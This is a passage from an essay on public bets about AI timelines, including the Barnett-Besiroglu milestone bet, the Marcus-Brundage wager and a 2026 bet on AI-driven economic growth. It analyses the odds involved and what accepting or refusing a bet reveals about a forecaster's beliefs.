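Forecasters can also avoid the problem by betting on milestones that should arrive before AI transforms the economy. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* responded to a post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years above 30%. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached. Readers could bet at even odds that two or more would be reached by the start of 2026, or stake three dollars to win one that this would happen by the start of 2030.

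Four of the milestones were test scores, including more than 80% in every subject of a broad knowledge benchmark called MMLU and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run costing $1 billion, a robot that could reliably load and unload a dishwasher, and a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Some readers objected that the bet did not test the post's claim. Anyone taking the 2030 terms needed to be 75% sure of two milestones, but the post had given only a 30% chance to dangerous AI. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who believed the post's claim should think them much more than 30% likely. Tomás B. accepted the 2026 bet, staking $500 against Barnett's $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500. Barnett said at the time that he would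 probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both long before the deadlines. A later commenter counted the test milestones as met and the dishwasher and Tesla milestones as still open.

In December 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the bet, which is still open. Soon after it began, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the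 bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

If the stakes are taken at face value, Brundage needs to be 91% sure to accept those odds. If he thought a donation after AGI would do a fifth as much good, he would need to be 98% sure. Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning, so his acceptance shows very little, and the announcement includes a request not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men have also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. If Brundage thinks that Marcus's charity would do 80% as much good as his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him $400. The pledge therefore reduces his potential loss but keeps the ratio at ten to one.

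The largest of these bets has no such pledge, and nobody pays in advance or puts money in escrow. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, agreed in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stake $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The document gives the implied probability as 20%. MacAskill's side must believe the probability is at least that high to expect to break even if a dollar keeps its value, but they would need 56% if a dollar in such a boom were worth a fifth as much to them.

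### Whether losing changed anyone's date

Barnett's timeline did get shorter. He later wrote that his median for AI radically transforming the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and his date for an AI scoring very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025. But he had announced the 2047 date in *Updating my AI timelines* in December 2022, three months before he conceded.

In that post, he attributes the change mainly to other things. Language models could keep up long chains of reasoning better than he had expected, a model he had built gave a median of 2037, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years instead of twenty. Almost everyone else had also shortened their timelines, and he moved towards them after allowing for a bandwagon effect. Aumann's theorem leads one to expect this kind of response to other people's opinions, and no bet was involved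 in it.

Barnett mostly learned from the bet that his milestones were poor. After a model did unexpectedly well on the mathematics test, he looked at the problems and found that most needed only routine methods. He moved his AGI median by only a few years. A reader argued that, having conceded, Barnett should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, but he disagreed.

His reply is defensible. Suppose he had thought the milestones had a 90% chance of being reached by 2026 if transformative AI was coming by 2035, and a 60% chance if it wasn't. Reaching them would multiply his odds on transformative AI by 1.5, raising a 20% probability to 27%. So even a bet that is lost completely can be weak evidence about the question behind it. According to Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett has since bet on the other side, backing AI to do well on Caplan's economics exams by January 2029.

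In April 2025, sixteen months after Besiroglu conceded his bet, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* introduced him and Erdil as expecting AGI in 2045 or later. He may have expected an even later date before the bet, but losing evidently did not persuade him that AGI was close.

### What a refusal shows

When few people accepted the 2022 offer, a reader wondered whether people's stated beliefs differed from their real ones. Barnett thought that most of them hadn't noticed how weak the benchmarks were. They also had other good reasons to decline, since even someone certain of winning the 2030 bet would have earned less than 4% a year on money locked up for nearly eight years, and would have had to trust two strangers to pay.

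Small bets are hardly worth arranging. Suppose Alice gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and Bob gives it 10%. She puts $35 into a pot, he puts in $65, and the winner takes the $100. Each expects to gain $25 if money keeps its value, which might not be worth the hours they spend agreeing on what counts as AGI. Barnett, who had used the wrong year's dollars in one of his conditions, concluded that good bets on timelines are very hard to write.

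Larger sums don't necessarily solve this. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Elon Musk in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus later publicised a bigger offer against Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Musk is one of the richest people in the world and could decline either bet just to avoid the bother.

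A sincere forecaster may also have risked more on the forecast outside the bet. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and apologised for the size of the stake. Its author had already given up a well-paid job in machine learning to work on AI safety, which cost him far more than any bet he could offer. Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. But a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 30% still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the loan, and may care more about preventing the catastrophe than about spending money before it.

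Refusing can be a rational response to the offer itself. Alice learns something about Bob's evidence from his willingness to bet, and if she takes it seriously she should lower her estimate, perhaps until the bet no longer appeals to her. She would then be behaving as the no-trade theorem requires. A refusal is more suspicious when a forecaster turns down a bet on good terms, with the money paid in advance and a clear criterion, and then repeats the same confident estimate the next day. Either the drawbacks I have described still put her off, or she trusts the estimate less when her money is at stake.

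Accepting a bet is better evidence of sincerity. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) repeats its author's quip that a bet is "a tax on bullshit", though he thinks neither side of the growth bet is guilty of it. But sincerity doesn't answer Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty, because that charge is about self-favouring priors. John and Mary, who each trusted their own glimpse of the car at 80%, would each stake $10 on its age and expect an average gain of $6, without any evidence of having better eyesight than the other.
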